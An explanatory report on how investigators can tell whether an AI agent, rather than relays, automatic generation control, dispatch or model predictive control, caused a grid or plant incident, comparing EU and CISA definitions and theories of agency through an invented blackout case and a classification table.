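# Telling an AI agent's part in a grid or plant incident from that of ordinary automation

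## How grids and plants act without people, and where AI agents enter

Power grids and industrial plants depend on machines that act without waiting for a person. A short circuit on a transmission line can wreck equipment before a control-room operator can read an alarm, so engineers have long left the first response to preset devices. Utilities are now also bringing in AI agents, software that uses a learned model to choose and carry out a series of actions toward a goal, usually through tools such as databases, simulators or control programs. After a blackout or plant shutdown, investigators may therefore have to work out whether an agent played a part, or whether older automation, a broken device, a person or an intruder explains the event.

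Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitors and controls physical equipment, as distinct from the information technology used in offices. On a grid, OT includes the sensors and circuit breakers in substations, the communication links that connect them to a control center, and the center's supervisory system (usually called SCADA), which collects measurements every few seconds and sends commands back. Operators watch the screens around the clock. CSIS's *AI for the Grid*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, describes their work as managing the condition of the grid in real time, which requires timely information to dispatch power stations, meet demand and maintain service.

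Most of what OT does by itself is conventional automation, which follows rules, settings or optimization models written by engineers and has no learned model choosing the action. Grids use four main kinds, which work at very different speeds.

### Four kinds of conventional automation

The fastest of these automatic systems is the protective relay, a device that opens a circuit breaker when measured current, voltage or frequency crosses its settings. For a simple overcurrent relay, an engineer sets the threshold between the largest current the line should carry in ordinary use and the smallest current a fault would produce. The engineer also sets a time delay so that the relay nearest a fault acts first and the ones behind it act only if it fails. On a high-voltage line, a modern relay can detect a fault within one or two cycles of the 60-hertz wave, or about 17 to 33 milliseconds, and the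 breaker needs a few more cycles to interrupt the current. Nobody approves the trip, and operators learn of it from an alarm. A relay of this kind measures only its own piece of the grid. If a healthy line carries so much power that its current stays above the threshold, the relay trips it just as it would for a fault. The relay has then worked correctly according to its settings, even if losing the line makes matters worse elsewhere.

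A remedial action scheme covers a wider area. It is a pre-planned automatic response, such as shedding generation, to a specified grid event. Suppose a group of power stations supplies a city over two parallel lines. If one line trips, its power shifts at once to the other, which may not be able to carry the total. Engineers simulate that loss in advance at many levels of flow and calculate how much generation must be shed to keep the remaining line within its limit. They put the results in a table that lists how many megawatts (MW) to shed at each level of flow. As flows change through the day, an operator or a computer "arms" the scheme by loading the amount that suits present conditions. When the scheme receives the signal that the line has tripped, it disconnects the chosen generators, often within a few tenths of a second, and power stations elsewhere make up the difference. In the simplest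 designs, the scheme does not check at that moment whether the armed amount is still right.

Automatic generation control (AGC) is slower and runs all the time. It is software that adjusts generator output every few seconds to hold grid frequency and scheduled power exchanges. A large grid consists of several control areas, each responsible for balancing its own supply and demand, and AGC works from a single number for each area, the area control error (ACE). Leaving out small corrections, such as the one for faulty meters, the North American formula is:

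ACE = (Tₐ − Tₛ) − 10B(fₐ − fₛ)

Here Tₐ and Tₛ are the area's actual and scheduled net exports of power in MW, and fₐ and fₛ are the actual and scheduled frequencies in hertz. B is the frequency bias, a measure of how much the area should help when frequency departs from schedule. By convention it is a negative number in MW per tenth of a hertz, and the factor of 10 converts it to MW per hertz.

For example, an area scheduled to export 500 MW might export only 480 while frequency has fallen from 60 to 59.98 hertz. With B at −100, each term is −20 MW, so ACE is −40 MW. The area is generating 40 MW too little, and AGC signals its generators to raise output. If the area had been exporting 520 MW at the same frequency, the terms would have cancelled and ACE would have been zero. AGC would not have corrected the extra 20 MW, because that is exactly the help the area is expected to provide to its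 neighbors when frequency is low. People decide the export schedule, the bias, which generators take part and how they share the work. The software then sets the size of each adjustment on its own, thousands of times a day, and operators normally step in only to suspend it or correct a bad input.

Dispatch optimization runs every few minutes, commonly every five in the organized US markets. The program looks for the generator outputs that minimize total generation cost while meeting demand, keeping each generator within its range, and keeping the flow on each line under its limit. If demand is 300 MW, a cheap plant can produce up to 200 MW, and an expensive one can cover the rest, the program would choose 200 MW from the cheap plant and 100 MW from the expensive one. If the line from the cheap plant can carry only 180 MW, it chooses 180 and 120. Engineers wrote the objective and constraints,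 generator owners submitted the prices, and the software calculates the outputs. Operators can override the result, but they do not redo the calculation. A wrong line limit in the model will produce a wrong dispatch even if the program runs correctly.

Industrial plants have similar layers of automation. In a refinery or waterworks, a controller opens and closes a valve many times a minute to hold a tank level or temperature at a value a person has set. A separate safety system shuts the process down if pressure or temperature crosses a fixed limit. Optimization software may sit above both and change the set values to save energy or raise output.

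In all of these, an engineer can, at least in principle, trace an action to a rule, setting or equation, even when the action is harmful. Relays with badly calculated thresholds have caused trouble on many grids, but an investigator can read the threshold, compare it with the recorded current and explain why the breaker opened.

### What an AI agent does differently

*HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design for making systems of AI agents open to investigation. It describes such agents as language models with tools, memory and the authority to pass tasks to other agents. The model receives a goal in ordinary words along with some data. It picks a tool, such as a database query, and software runs the query and returns the result. The model uses that result to pick the next step, and the cycle repeats until the model produces an answer or changes something.

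An AI agent in a control room might be asked to review the evening's protection settings. It could look up line flows, run a simulation, compare the outcome with the present settings, and then either write a suggestion for the operator or enter a new value itself. People choose the goal, the tools and the permissions, but no engineer writes out the steps, and the same request can lead to a different sequence the next day.

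Much of what utilities call AI is not an agent. A program that has learned to forecast tomorrow's demand from past weather, for example, only returns a number. EEPower's *Arizona's AI Docket Previews What Utilities Will Need To Prove* (2026), an industry article, points out that when a demand forecast drifts, the utility buys the wrong amount of power, whereas drift in software that balances the grid can immediately send equipment a wrong command. That comparison concerns learned software in general. An agent can resemble either type, depending on whether it is permitted only to make suggestions or also to control equipment.

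### AI in utilities in late 2026

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the reliability standards for the continent's high-voltage grid, published a white paper on AI in real-time operations in November 2024. According to the American Public Power Association's summary, NERC noted the rush of new products and the growing complexity of the power system. NERC wanted human operators to have the final say. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, from the Texas grid operator ERCOT in August 2025, lists only two machine-learning uses at the time. One tool forecast battery charge and large flexible loads, and the other detected odd market prices. The paper describes language models as promising "supportive tools" under expert oversight, but says their weaknesses include a lack of safety guardrails and poor adaptation to physical principles.

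By 2026 state regulators had started asking what AI utilities were using. Arizona's commission opened an inquiry in March. On 17 September New York's Public Service Commission began an audit of gas, water and electric utilities, according to *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'* (Walton, 2026). The order requires a complete inventory of AI uses along with the policies that govern them (Utility Dive, 2026). Its definition of an AI system is broad enough to cover forecasting models as well as agents. Utilities will have to report twice a year, according to *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (The News International, 2026).

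Most of the known uses of AI in New York do not involve direct control of grid equipment. *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (King, 2026) mentions facility inspections, outage modeling and customer service. The state's power authority analyzes drone images to manage vegetation, and National Grid uses a system called GridCARE to look for spare capacity for large new customers. But the commission said the full extent of AI in utility operations "remains unclear", according to Utility Dive, and it has ordered an inventory.

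Connecticut's attorney general and consumer counsel asked for a similar review in October. Greenwich Free Press' *AG Tong and Consumer Counsel Coleman Petition PURA for Probe* reports the same complaint, that nobody outside the companies knows how widely they use AI. The operational failures the petitioners cite are in forecasting. For example, California wildfires grew ten times bigger than a utility's AI had predicted. The petitioners cite no case of software taking a wrong action on the grid, but they want the review to cover grid and power plant operations, and they want utilities to state the level of human oversight for each system.

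Some AI tools now support grid operators more directly. EPRI (2026), the power industry's research institute, offers one that answers plain-English questions about control-room alarms and ranks the alarms by urgency. Larson (2026) reports in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* that the US Department of Energy is funding AI to help manage grid operations and support operators in real time. PJM, the largest US grid operator, and Duke Energy have used AI to streamline parts of the process for connecting new plants, according to Canary Media's *These AI tools could help get clean power onto the grid faster*. At an engineering conference in Montreal in 2026, practitioners held a panel on generative and agentic AI in grid operations. OATI, the software vendor that convened the panel, writes in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* that the question was what is actually running in control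 rooms.

Santee Cooper, South Carolina's state-owned utility, has stated most clearly that it intends to use agents. In September 2026 it said it would use agentic AI to "execute multi-step processes autonomously", while leaving accountability and risk management with people. Utility Dive reports that the company declined to say which processes. The uses it did describe were weather, demand and financial forecasting, so the agents may have little to do with equipment.

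Software from the company Emerald AI does affect physical load, by reducing data centers' power use when a utility requests it. In a British test, it cut an AI data center's load by more than a third in under a minute. The company describes it as an orchestration and optimization layer that works within limits both sides agree in advance, and says utilities keep full authority over dispatch. By that description, it is closer to dispatch optimization than to an agent. Sean Burri, an engineer at Dominion Energy, wrote in Utility Dive in May that AI agents for running microgrids (small local grids) were in active development.

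None of these accounts describes an AI agent with unsupervised control over a transmission grid's breakers or protection schemes, but such an agent may still exist. EEPower says that most utilities run more AI than their leaders realize, some of it inside vendors' platforms and control systems, and Santee Cooper's silence shows that the public may learn little even about an announced project. It seems safe to say that utilities mostly use AI to forecast, inspect and advise, and that the people who operate the grid have started to receive that advice.

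Utilities' record-keeping may lag behind their use of AI. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) quotes an expert who said in October that most utilities "could not reconstruct" what an AI system had read and done, or why. This is one person's judgment, not a survey, but if it is even roughly right, an investigator could know that an agent was running and still be unable to tell what it did.

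### Three questions, and a case to try them on

Disputes about an incident often mix questions that need different evidence. Sardianos and colleagues separate them into what happened, what caused it, and who is answerable.

A bad relay setting shows the difference between what happened, what caused it and who must answer for it. The relay's own log can establish that a breaker opened at a certain moment with a certain current on the line. Finding the cause takes engineering work, which may show that someone calculated the threshold for an older, thinner conductor. Whether the consultant who did the calculation or the utility that accepted it must answer for the outage depends on contracts, duties and law. Attribution here means establishing what kind of thing caused an incident, so it can succeed while responsibility stays in dispute for years.

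Sardianos and colleagues hold that regulators and courts require only the answer about accountability. That seems too strong for power grids. Reliability bodies study disturbances largely to prevent future ones, so the cause matters even if nobody is penalized.

An invented case makes it possible to take up these questions with the facts fixed. It uses the arrangement described earlier, in which a remedial action scheme protects one line against the loss of another. An AI agent reviews the settings and makes suggestions, and an operator accepts or rejects them. The facts are these:

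1. The scheme is armed to shed 600 MW of generation if the first line trips, which is the right amount for the power then flowing.
2. The agent works from a stale reading, one that has stopped updating and shows less flow than there is. It proposes to cut the armed amount to 300 MW.
3. The proposal reaches the operator among 40 suggestions. The operator accepts it, and the new value takes effect.
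4. Lightning strikes the first line, and its relay trips it.
5. The scheme sheds 300 MW, as armed.
6. Too much power is left for the second line, which overloads. Its relay trips it, correctly by its settings.
7. Customers who were using 400 MW between them lose power.

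## Where a line between automation and an AI agent can be drawn

In the invented blackout, two relays opened breakers, a remedial action scheme shed generation, and an AI agent proposed a setting. Most people would call only the agent AI, but it is hard to state a rule that agrees with them here and also classifies other systems sensibly. Engineers, lawmakers and philosophers have tried at least five criteria: acting without a person, pursuing an objective, learning from data, inferring outputs instead of following written rules, and choosing among open-ended actions. Investigators who use different criteria will count different incidents as involving AI.

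### Acting alone and pursuing an objective

Autonomy is the most popular criterion for drawing this line. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) compared seven definitions of an agent from computer science and found some form of autonomy in every one. They define autonomy as the capacity to act without external direction or control. For an incident, the precise test would be whether the system carried out the action without a person approving it beforehand.

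One of the seven definitions, from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 textbook, covers anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors. A relay easily meets this definition because it has a current sensor and a breaker, and so do AGC, a remedial action scheme and a household thermostat. In the invented blackout, the relays and the remedial action scheme meet this criterion but the AI agent does not, because they acted without anyone's approval, while the agent made a proposal that an operator accepted.

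Russell and Norvig also used "autonomy" in another sense. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a review of 21 works on agentic AI, reports that many authors rely on their remark that a system lacks autonomy to the extent that it depends on its designer's prior knowledge rather than on its own percepts and learning. A relay depends completely on its designer's knowledge, so it has no autonomy in this sense. This definition does separate a relay from a language model, but only because it makes learning the criterion.

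In the strict sense, a system pursues an objective if it compares possible outputs by their expected effect on some quantity and picks the best one. A relay only compares a current with a threshold. AGC comes closer because it drives the area control error toward zero, but it follows a formula and doesn't compare alternatives. Dispatch optimization meets the definition because it searches for the cheapest set of generator outputs.

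So does model predictive control (MPC), which refineries and chemical plants have used for decades. An MPC program contains a mathematical model of the plant. Every minute or so it predicts how temperatures, levels and flows would respond to different sequences of valve moves. It finds the sequence with the lowest cost, makes only the first move, then takes new measurements and starts again. Suppose the level in a tank is 50, the target is 54, and each extra 1% of valve opening raises the level by 2. Engineers might write the cost of opening the valve by u percent as:

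cost = (level − 54)² + 4u², where level = 50 + 2u

The first term penalizes missing the target and the second penalizes large valve moves. Leaving the valve alone gives a total of 16. Opening it by 2% reaches the target but also gives 16. The lowest total is 8, at u = 1, so the program opens the valve by 1%, predicts a level of 52, and deals with the remaining gap at the next step.

Engineers wrote every part of that calculation. If having an objective were enough to make a system an AI agent, a great deal of ordinary plant control would qualify.

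### Learning from data: the Yokogawa controller

A system has learned if a training procedure, rather than an engineer, set the numbers that turn its inputs into outputs. One way to train a controller is reinforcement learning, in which software tries out actions, receives a score called a reward, and gradually shifts toward actions that score well. For the tank, the reward could be the same cost with a minus sign. After enough trials in a simulator, the controller would have a rule that opens the valve by about 1% when the level is 50. Someone watching the valve could not tell this controller from the MPC program. But an engineer can read the MPC program's model and redo the calculation, whereas the trained rule came out of the trials and nobody wrote it.

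Controllers of this kind already run parts of chemical plants. In January and February 2022, the Japanese automation company Yokogawa and the chemical maker JSR let one operate a distillation column for 35 days. The column separated two substances with similar boiling points. According to Yokogawa (2022), the controller had to keep the liquid at the right level and the product within specification while using as much waste heat as possible, and a change in the weather could disrupt all three. Experienced operators had been setting the valves by hand because neither PID control nor advanced process control, the family that includes MPC, had worked. PID control, the standard feedback loop, corrects a valve according to the size, duration and rate of change of an error, and it works poorly when there are several disturbances at once.

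The engineers built a simulator from the plant's design data, and the learning algorithm, FKDPP, worked out its control rule in the simulator. They then compared the rule with past operating records, including those from times when something had gone wrong. They also ran it against live data and asked veteran operators whether its instructions made sense. They connected it to the column only after these checks. The plant's existing interlocks, which block unsafe actions, stayed in place, and the companies prepared a response in case the AI malfunctioned. During the 35 days, people essentially only monitored it.

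The trial resumed after a maintenance shutdown, and the plant's new owner, ENEOS Materials, formally adopted the controller in March 2023 after almost a year of operation. Yokogawa (2023) reports that the controller used 40% less steam than manual control and coped with swings of about 40°C in outdoor temperature. Takamitsu Matsubara, a professor at the institute that helped develop the algorithm, said that the key to reinforcement learning is the design of the reward function. People therefore still decide what counts as good control, although they don't write the rule that achieves it.

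Yokogawa has since put several such controllers in charge of removing acid gas at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (2025) reports early results of 10–15% less steam and amine (the chemical that absorbs the gas) and about 5% less power. These are the companies' own figures, from an evaluation that was still under way. The technology became a standard product feature on 19 November 2026, when Yokogawa's *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026) announced a version of its CENTUM plant control system with built-in AI functions. Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026), an AI-written news summary, adds that the learned controller runs in the same field station as the plant's other control loops and operators follow it on their usual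 screens, as they would a PID loop.

The name for FKDPP has changed more than the method. In 2022 Yokogawa called it "autonomous control AI", defined as AI that works out the best control method independently and can, to a certain extent, handle situations it has not met before. In October 2025 the company announced "multiple autonomous control AI agents" that used the same algorithm (Yokogawa, 2025), and *Yokogawa implements agentic AI for Aramco* (Payne, 2025) shortened this to "agentic AI". Santee Cooper used the same phrase for software that carries out multi-step processes, which may have nothing in common with a valve controller. A search of incident reports for "agent" could find the Saudi plant and miss the Japanese one.

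The learning criterion sorts these controllers correctly but works less well for other systems. A demand forecast is learned but takes no action. Engineers commonly fit some of the parameters in an MPC model to test data from the plant, which is a modest form of learning. The criterion would also exclude a hand-coded planner that could devise long switching sequences on a grid, however much freedom the planner had.

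### Inference, and two official definitions

The European Union's AI Act defines AI systems by their ability to infer, which covers learned systems and some hand-built ones. Under the Act, an AI system is a machine-based system that is designed to operate with some autonomy and may adapt after deployment. For explicit or implicit objectives, it "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions, recommendations or decisions.

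The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (July 2025) explain how much each element of the definition matters. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. Autonomy requires very little. A program has enough if someone types in data and the program produces an output that no person exactly specified. Learning after deployment is optional, and objectives can be implicit, so that an observer has to work them out from the system's behavior. But a system must be able to infer, which excludes systems "based on the rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations".

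The Commission judges whether a system infers largely by how it was built. A system can qualify as AI if its makers used techniques that derive a model or algorithm from data, or that draw conclusions from knowledge encoded by experts. This gives clear answers for some equipment. A relay is not an AI system because it follows a threshold that a person set, and the same reasoning should exclude AGC. The Yokogawa controller is an AI system because it uses reinforcement learning, which the Commission lists as a qualifying technique. Any system built on a language model also qualifies.

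Optimization is much harder to place. In paragraph 39, the Commission lists "search and optimisation methods" among the logic- and knowledge-based approaches that count as AI techniques, so dispatch optimization and MPC would seem to be AI systems. But paragraph 42 excludes systems that improve mathematical optimization, or that accelerate or approximate well-established optimization methods. The Commission excludes them because they can infer but do not go beyond "basic data processing". It adds that many years of established use may be one sign of this.

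Read literally, paragraph 39 covers optimization itself, while paragraph 42 covers aids to it, such as a learned model that estimates a good starting point for the solver. An ordinary dispatch program might then be an AI system even though a neural network added to speed it up would not be. Presumably no one intended this. The remark about long use suggests that dispatch optimization should also be excluded, since grid operators have relied on it for decades.

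The Commission's examples do not settle where the line falls. It excludes a satellite system that uses machine learning to predict traffic and allocate power and bandwidth, reasoning that the system performs about as well as established methods. Allocating generation among power stations is a fairly similar task. But the Commission treats software that estimates energy consumption from smart meters and weather forecasts as an AI system.

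The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a rights group, objected when the first version appeared in February 2025. *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) makes three complaints. The first concerns paragraph 42, which gives linear and logistic regression as examples of established methods. The Council argues that logistic regression falls within the Act when an authority uses it to decide, for instance, who is eligible for public benefits. Second, the Council argues that the Commission contradicts the Act's own recital 12 by describing systems that infer but do not qualify. It reads the recital as saying that enabling any one of learning, reasoning or modelling takes a system beyond basic data processing. Third, it argues that neither how long people have used a system nor how well it performs should matter, although the Commission uses performance to exclude simple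 prediction systems. The July text still contains the passages that the Council criticised.

The objection to counting a method's age matters most for investigators. A dispatch program chooses outputs the same way in its first year as in its thirtieth. Engineers do know more about how an old method fails, which helps an investigation, but the method itself hasn't changed. If age counted, the Yokogawa controller could stop being AI in the 2040s without any change to its code.

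American agencies and their partners drew a much wider boundary in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published in December 2025 with eight other agencies, including British, Australian and German ones. The guidance takes its definition of AI from a US statute. The full definition covers a machine-based system that can, for human-defined objectives, make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments. Such a system perceives an environment, abstracts what it perceives into models by automated analysis, and uses those models to formulate options. The main text gives a shorter version that omits the part about models. A relay arguably fits the shorter version, since it makes a decision from a human setting and a machine measurement,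 but it would be hard to fit under the full one.

The agencies then describe a category of AI that does no machine learning. They write that in OT it includes ladder logic and a class of safety instrumented systems, the separate shutdown systems in plants. Ladder logic is a language for programming industrial controllers, laid out like a wiring diagram. A typical line starts a pump if one switch is closed and the level in a tank is low. People write these rules, so a pump controller programmed this way would be non-learning AI under the American guidance but not AI at all under the European guidelines.

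The disagreement is smaller in practice than it looks. The agencies focus on machine learning, language models and AI agents because these raise more complex safety and security problems, and say only that readers may apply the advice to other automation too. They define AI agents as software that can process data, make decisions and "initiate autonomous actions using AI and ML models". The Yokogawa controller does all three, so the 2025 label is accurate under this definition.

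The Commission had to decide which products the AI Act covers, and the agencies wanted plant owners to take precautions, so neither text was written for finding causes. A wide definition does little harm in a list of precautions, but in a count of incidents it would include every badly programmed pump as an AI failure. Official definitions of an AI incident can have the same problem when they build on a definition of an AI system.

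### Choosing among open-ended actions

A system's actions are open-ended if no engineer fixed the list or numerical range it chooses from. In a 2023 definition collected by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, Shavit and colleagues describe agentic systems as pursuing goals over time "without their behavior having been specified in advance". A relay can trip or not trip, and AGC can raise or lower the output of certain generators. The first Yokogawa controller set two valves, according to Le Fil IA. A language model that can write database queries and run scripts, however, may take steps that nobody at the utility considered.

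This is probably the closest of the five to what people mean when they say "agent". But the answer depends on which step one examines. Suppose the utility in the invented case had let the agent enter the armed amount itself, as any number from 0 to 600 MW. That final action would come from a range as closed as a valve's. What is open is the path to it, including which readings the agent looked up, whether it ran a simulation, and whether it noticed that a reading had stopped updating. (With an agent that writes control code, the final action is open too.)

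The criterion also excludes too much. It groups the Yokogawa controller with the relay, although the controller used a learned rule to move valves on a column of butadiene, a flammable gas. An investigator of an accident there would surely not rule out AI's involvement just because the controller could only turn two valves.

### Theories of agency

The philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the intentional stance offers one way to draw the line. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) summarizes it as the view that an agent is something whose behavior we can usefully understand as trying to optimize an objective. Anyone who knows a relay's threshold can already predict everything it will do, so it doesn't help to say that the relay wants to protect its line. For dispatch optimization, guessing that the software will choose the cheapest workable mix is a good shortcut through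 a calculation with thousands of variables. For a language-model agent, knowing the goal may be the only practical way to predict what it will do.

The word "usefully" is a problem because what is useful depends on the observer. An operator may find it helpful to treat a model predictive control (MPC) program as trying to save steam, while the engineer who wrote it thinks only of the equations. Orseau and colleagues tried to remove the observer by asking whether describing a system's objective allows a shorter description of its behavior. Kenton and colleagues point out that this test fails when a system has very few possible behaviors, because the description is already short. A relay that either trips or does not trip is such a system. They also object that Orseau's approach considers only what a system actually does. On that basis, a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe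 could be mistaken for something trying to stop the water.

Their own proposal turns on what would happen if the world worked differently. A system is an agent if it would change its policy, meaning its rule for turning observations into actions, if its actions had different effects. Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go only three times in four, and otherwise slides the opposite way. If it heads right, it gets the cheese with probability:

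0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

The mouse has a 0.30 probability of getting the cheese if it heads left and a higher one if it heads right, so it heads right. The experimenter then moves the cheese so that it is on the right with probability 0.1, and lets the mouse find out. The two probabilities swap, and the mouse starts heading left. That change is the evidence that it was going right to get the cheese. The rock, by contrast, would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

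Kenton and colleagues make this precise with a two-layer causal graph. One layer contains ordinary variables, such as the mouse's choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese, and the other contains a "mechanism" for each variable, which sets how that variable depends on the others. The experimenter changes one mechanism at a time, early enough for the system to adapt, and observes which other mechanisms change. If the rule behind the mouse's choice changes when the cheese's likely location does, the choice was a decision and the cheese was its goal.

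Suppose someone refits the valve on the tank from earlier so that each extra 1% of opening lowers the level by 2. The MPC program, which engineers wrote, adapts once its model includes the new relationship. It finds that the lowest cost is now at u = −1 and closes the valve. The trained controller keeps opening the valve because its rule was fixed when training ended. Kenton and colleagues accept that a trained policy is generally not an agent, but they count the training process that produced it as one. They treat a thermostat the same way. It would not adapt if the heater began to cool the room, but its designers would have built it differently had they known, so the thermostat together with its design process counts as an agent.

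The MPC result needs a qualification, because the program adapts only if a person or another program updates its model. One analyst might call that informing the program, and another might call it redesigning the program. Kenton and colleagues admit that their method leaves room for this disagreement, because what counts as a decision depends on which variables the analyst puts in the graph. In the ENEOS case, the same control model kept working after the plant was modified. This is evidence that one rule was good enough for both versions of the plant, but not that the controller would have changed its rule if it had needed to.

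A language-model agent can do better than a frozen valve controller here, even though its training has usually stopped too. If an engineer writes in its instructions that the valve now works backwards, it may well change its plan. Kenton and colleagues mention that humans are easy to test because you can tell them about a change in plain language, and a language model can be tested the same way. An engineer would still need to test whether a particular agent responds properly to the note.

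Including the design process is a problem in an investigation because a relay together with its engineer would also be an agent, and so would nearly every machine on the grid. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) offers an account that leaves the design process out. Its test is whether a machine's internal states can be consistently interpreted as beliefs within a POMDP, a standard mathematical model of choosing actions without seeing the whole situation. But even a machine with no outputs can have an interpretation in which it influences the world, so the account is not much help to someone who wants to know what opened a breaker.

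*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) builds on Kenton's definition and requires, among other conditions, that an agent can represent how actions lead to outcomes. The MPC program clearly meets this condition because its model consists of equations that relate actions to outcomes. A relay does not meet it, and a trained valve controller might not either, because training can give the controller a rule for choosing actions without a way to predict their results.

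### Seven cases in one table

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give up on a single line and grade systems from 0 to 5 on four dimensions:

- **Autonomy (A)** rises from complete dependence on a person (A.0) to a single automated task (A.1), then a range of tasks with a person ready to take over (A.2). At A.3 the system does most tasks alone but needs human input on critical points, and at A.5 it works with no oversight.
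- **Efficacy (E)** combines how much a system can change with where it acts. A limited set of actions scores E.1 in a simulation, E.2 if a person has to carry the actions out, and E.3 if the system acts directly on physical things. Comprehensive control of a physical environment scores E.5, and critical infrastructure controllers are one of their examples.
- **Goal complexity (GC)** starts with no goal (GC.0) and a single goal that the system pursues directly (GC.1). GC.2 means one goal but a complicated sequence of actions, and GC.4 means many subgoals that the system has to balance.
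- **Generality (G)** runs from one task (G.1) to every cognitive task a human can do (G.5). A system at G.3 works across several different kinds of task.

They rated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from 2024, A.3, E.3, GC.4 and G.3 when it could use tools, and Waymo's self-driving car A.4, E.4, GC.4 and G.2. They did not rate grid or plant equipment, so the profiles in the table apply their levels to new cases, and someone else could reasonably move several of the ratings by a step. The language-model adviser, like the tool in the invented case, can only make suggestions. The agent beside it uses the same model but can enter settings itself.

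| | Relay | AGC | Dispatch optimization | MPC | Reinforcement-learning controller | Language-model adviser | Language-model agent with write access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acts without a person | Yes | Yes | Yes, operators can override | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Pursues an objective | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes, through its reward in training | Yes, as instructed | Yes, as instructed |
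| Learned from data | No | No | No | Some model values | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Open-ended actions | No | No | No | No | No | Only in what it suggests | Yes |
| AI system for the European Commission | No | No | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Closest category in the guidance from CISA and partners | Non-learning AI | Non-learning AI | Non-learning AI | Non-learning AI | Machine learning, also AI agent | Language model | AI agent |
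| Dennett: useful to treat as having a goal | No | Hardly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kenton and colleagues: would adapt, without its designers | No | No | If its model is updated | If its model is updated | No | Probably, if told | Probably, if told |
| Profile on the scales of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | A.1, E.3, GC.1, G.1 | A.1, E.4, GC.1, G.1 | A.1, E.4, GC.2, G.1 | A.1, E.3, GC.2, G.1 | A.1, E.3, GC.2, G.1 | A.2, E.3, GC.4, G.3 | A.3, E.4, GC.4, G.3 |

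Nearly every test that draws any distinction classes the relay as automation and the language-model agent with write access as an AI agent. The disputes are about the systems in between, especially MPC and the reinforcement-learning controller. Of these two, a test based on learning counts only the reinforcement-learning controller as AI, Kenton's test if anything gives MPC the stronger claim to be an agent, and the four-part profile does not distinguish them.

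### A line or a profile

There is a good case for recording a system's profile instead of arguing about where the line falls. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel warn that without gradations, regulators may apply identical standards to very different agents, creating needless barriers for some and dangerous gaps for others. Incident records would have the same problem, because a single box marked "AI" would cover both a valve controller that can do one thing and a language model that can do hundreds.

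A profile also changes when a system's permissions change. The last two columns of the table describe the same model with different permissions, and a utility could move from one to the other in an afternoon. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call profiles dynamic for this reason. The European Commission similarly notes that recommendations become decisions if something applies them automatically. In its 2022 announcement, Yokogawa distinguished three ways to use AI in a plant: it can set a valve directly, enter a target for an existing control loop, or suggest a target to an operator. All three could be described as "AI", but they would leave quite different evidence after an accident.

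But counting incidents and imposing legal duties both require categories. Grades are also open to dispute, because the scales are loose and a vendor facing a lawsuit would have good reason to argue that its product was an E.2 rather than an E.4. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe their efficacy grades as heuristics to apply in advance, and they call for closer analysis of each sector.

The autonomy scale fits the grid especially badly. It was adapted from a scale for self-driving cars and largely measures how many tasks a system can handle alone. A relay therefore scores A.1, near the bottom, although it acts too fast for anyone to step in.

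The most serious problem is that none of the four dimensions covers where a system's rule came from. That is why MPC and the trained controller have identical profiles, even though they would need different investigations. With MPC, an engineer can take the recorded measurements, put them through the model, and find the wrong number or the badly chosen penalty. With the trained controller, the engineer can run the rule again to see what it does, but then has to look for the reason in the simulator, the reward and the training. (Yokogawa lists "explainable operation" among the benefits of its algorithm, so the gap may be narrower for some products than for others.)

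It therefore seems best to keep one yes-or-no question, whether a learned model selected the action or the proposal that led to it, and attach the profile to the answer. MPC and dispatch optimization then remain conventional automation, even if engineers fitted some of their numbers to data, because a written calculation determines the action. The Yokogawa controller falls on the AI side of the line. It also meets the broad definition of an AI agent, since it uses a learned model to choose and carry out a series of actions toward a goal, though its profile shows that it is a narrow one.

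This will not settle every case. A dispatch program may use a demand forecast from a learned model, and a bad forecast can produce a bad dispatch. CISA and its partners would call this an "AI-enabled OT system", a term that covers any OT system or network with at least one AI component. As forecasting tools spread, the term could soon describe most of the grid. Asking the question of each component in turn is more informative. In the invented blackout, the answer is yes for the 300 MW figure and no for the two relays and the remedial action scheme, which shed exactly what its settings specified.

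## How official schemes classify the causes of an incident

NERC oversees the study of disturbances on the North American grid and keeps the list of causes that analysts choose from. The list has no label for an action selected by a learned model, even when an investigator has established that this happened. Because analysts use the list to count events and look for trends, they can easily miss a kind of cause that has no label.

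### From disturbance to root cause

Under NERC's *Electric Reliability Organization Event Analysis Process* (2019), analysts try to find out what happened, why it happened, and how to prevent it from happening again. The sequence of events is a timeline of what happened, usually pieced together from the clocks in relays, breakers and control-center computers. The root cause explains why it happened. *Reliability 201* (Penney, 2024), a set of training slides from the Texas regional reliability body, defines a root cause as the most basic reason for a problem, one whose correction would have prevented it.

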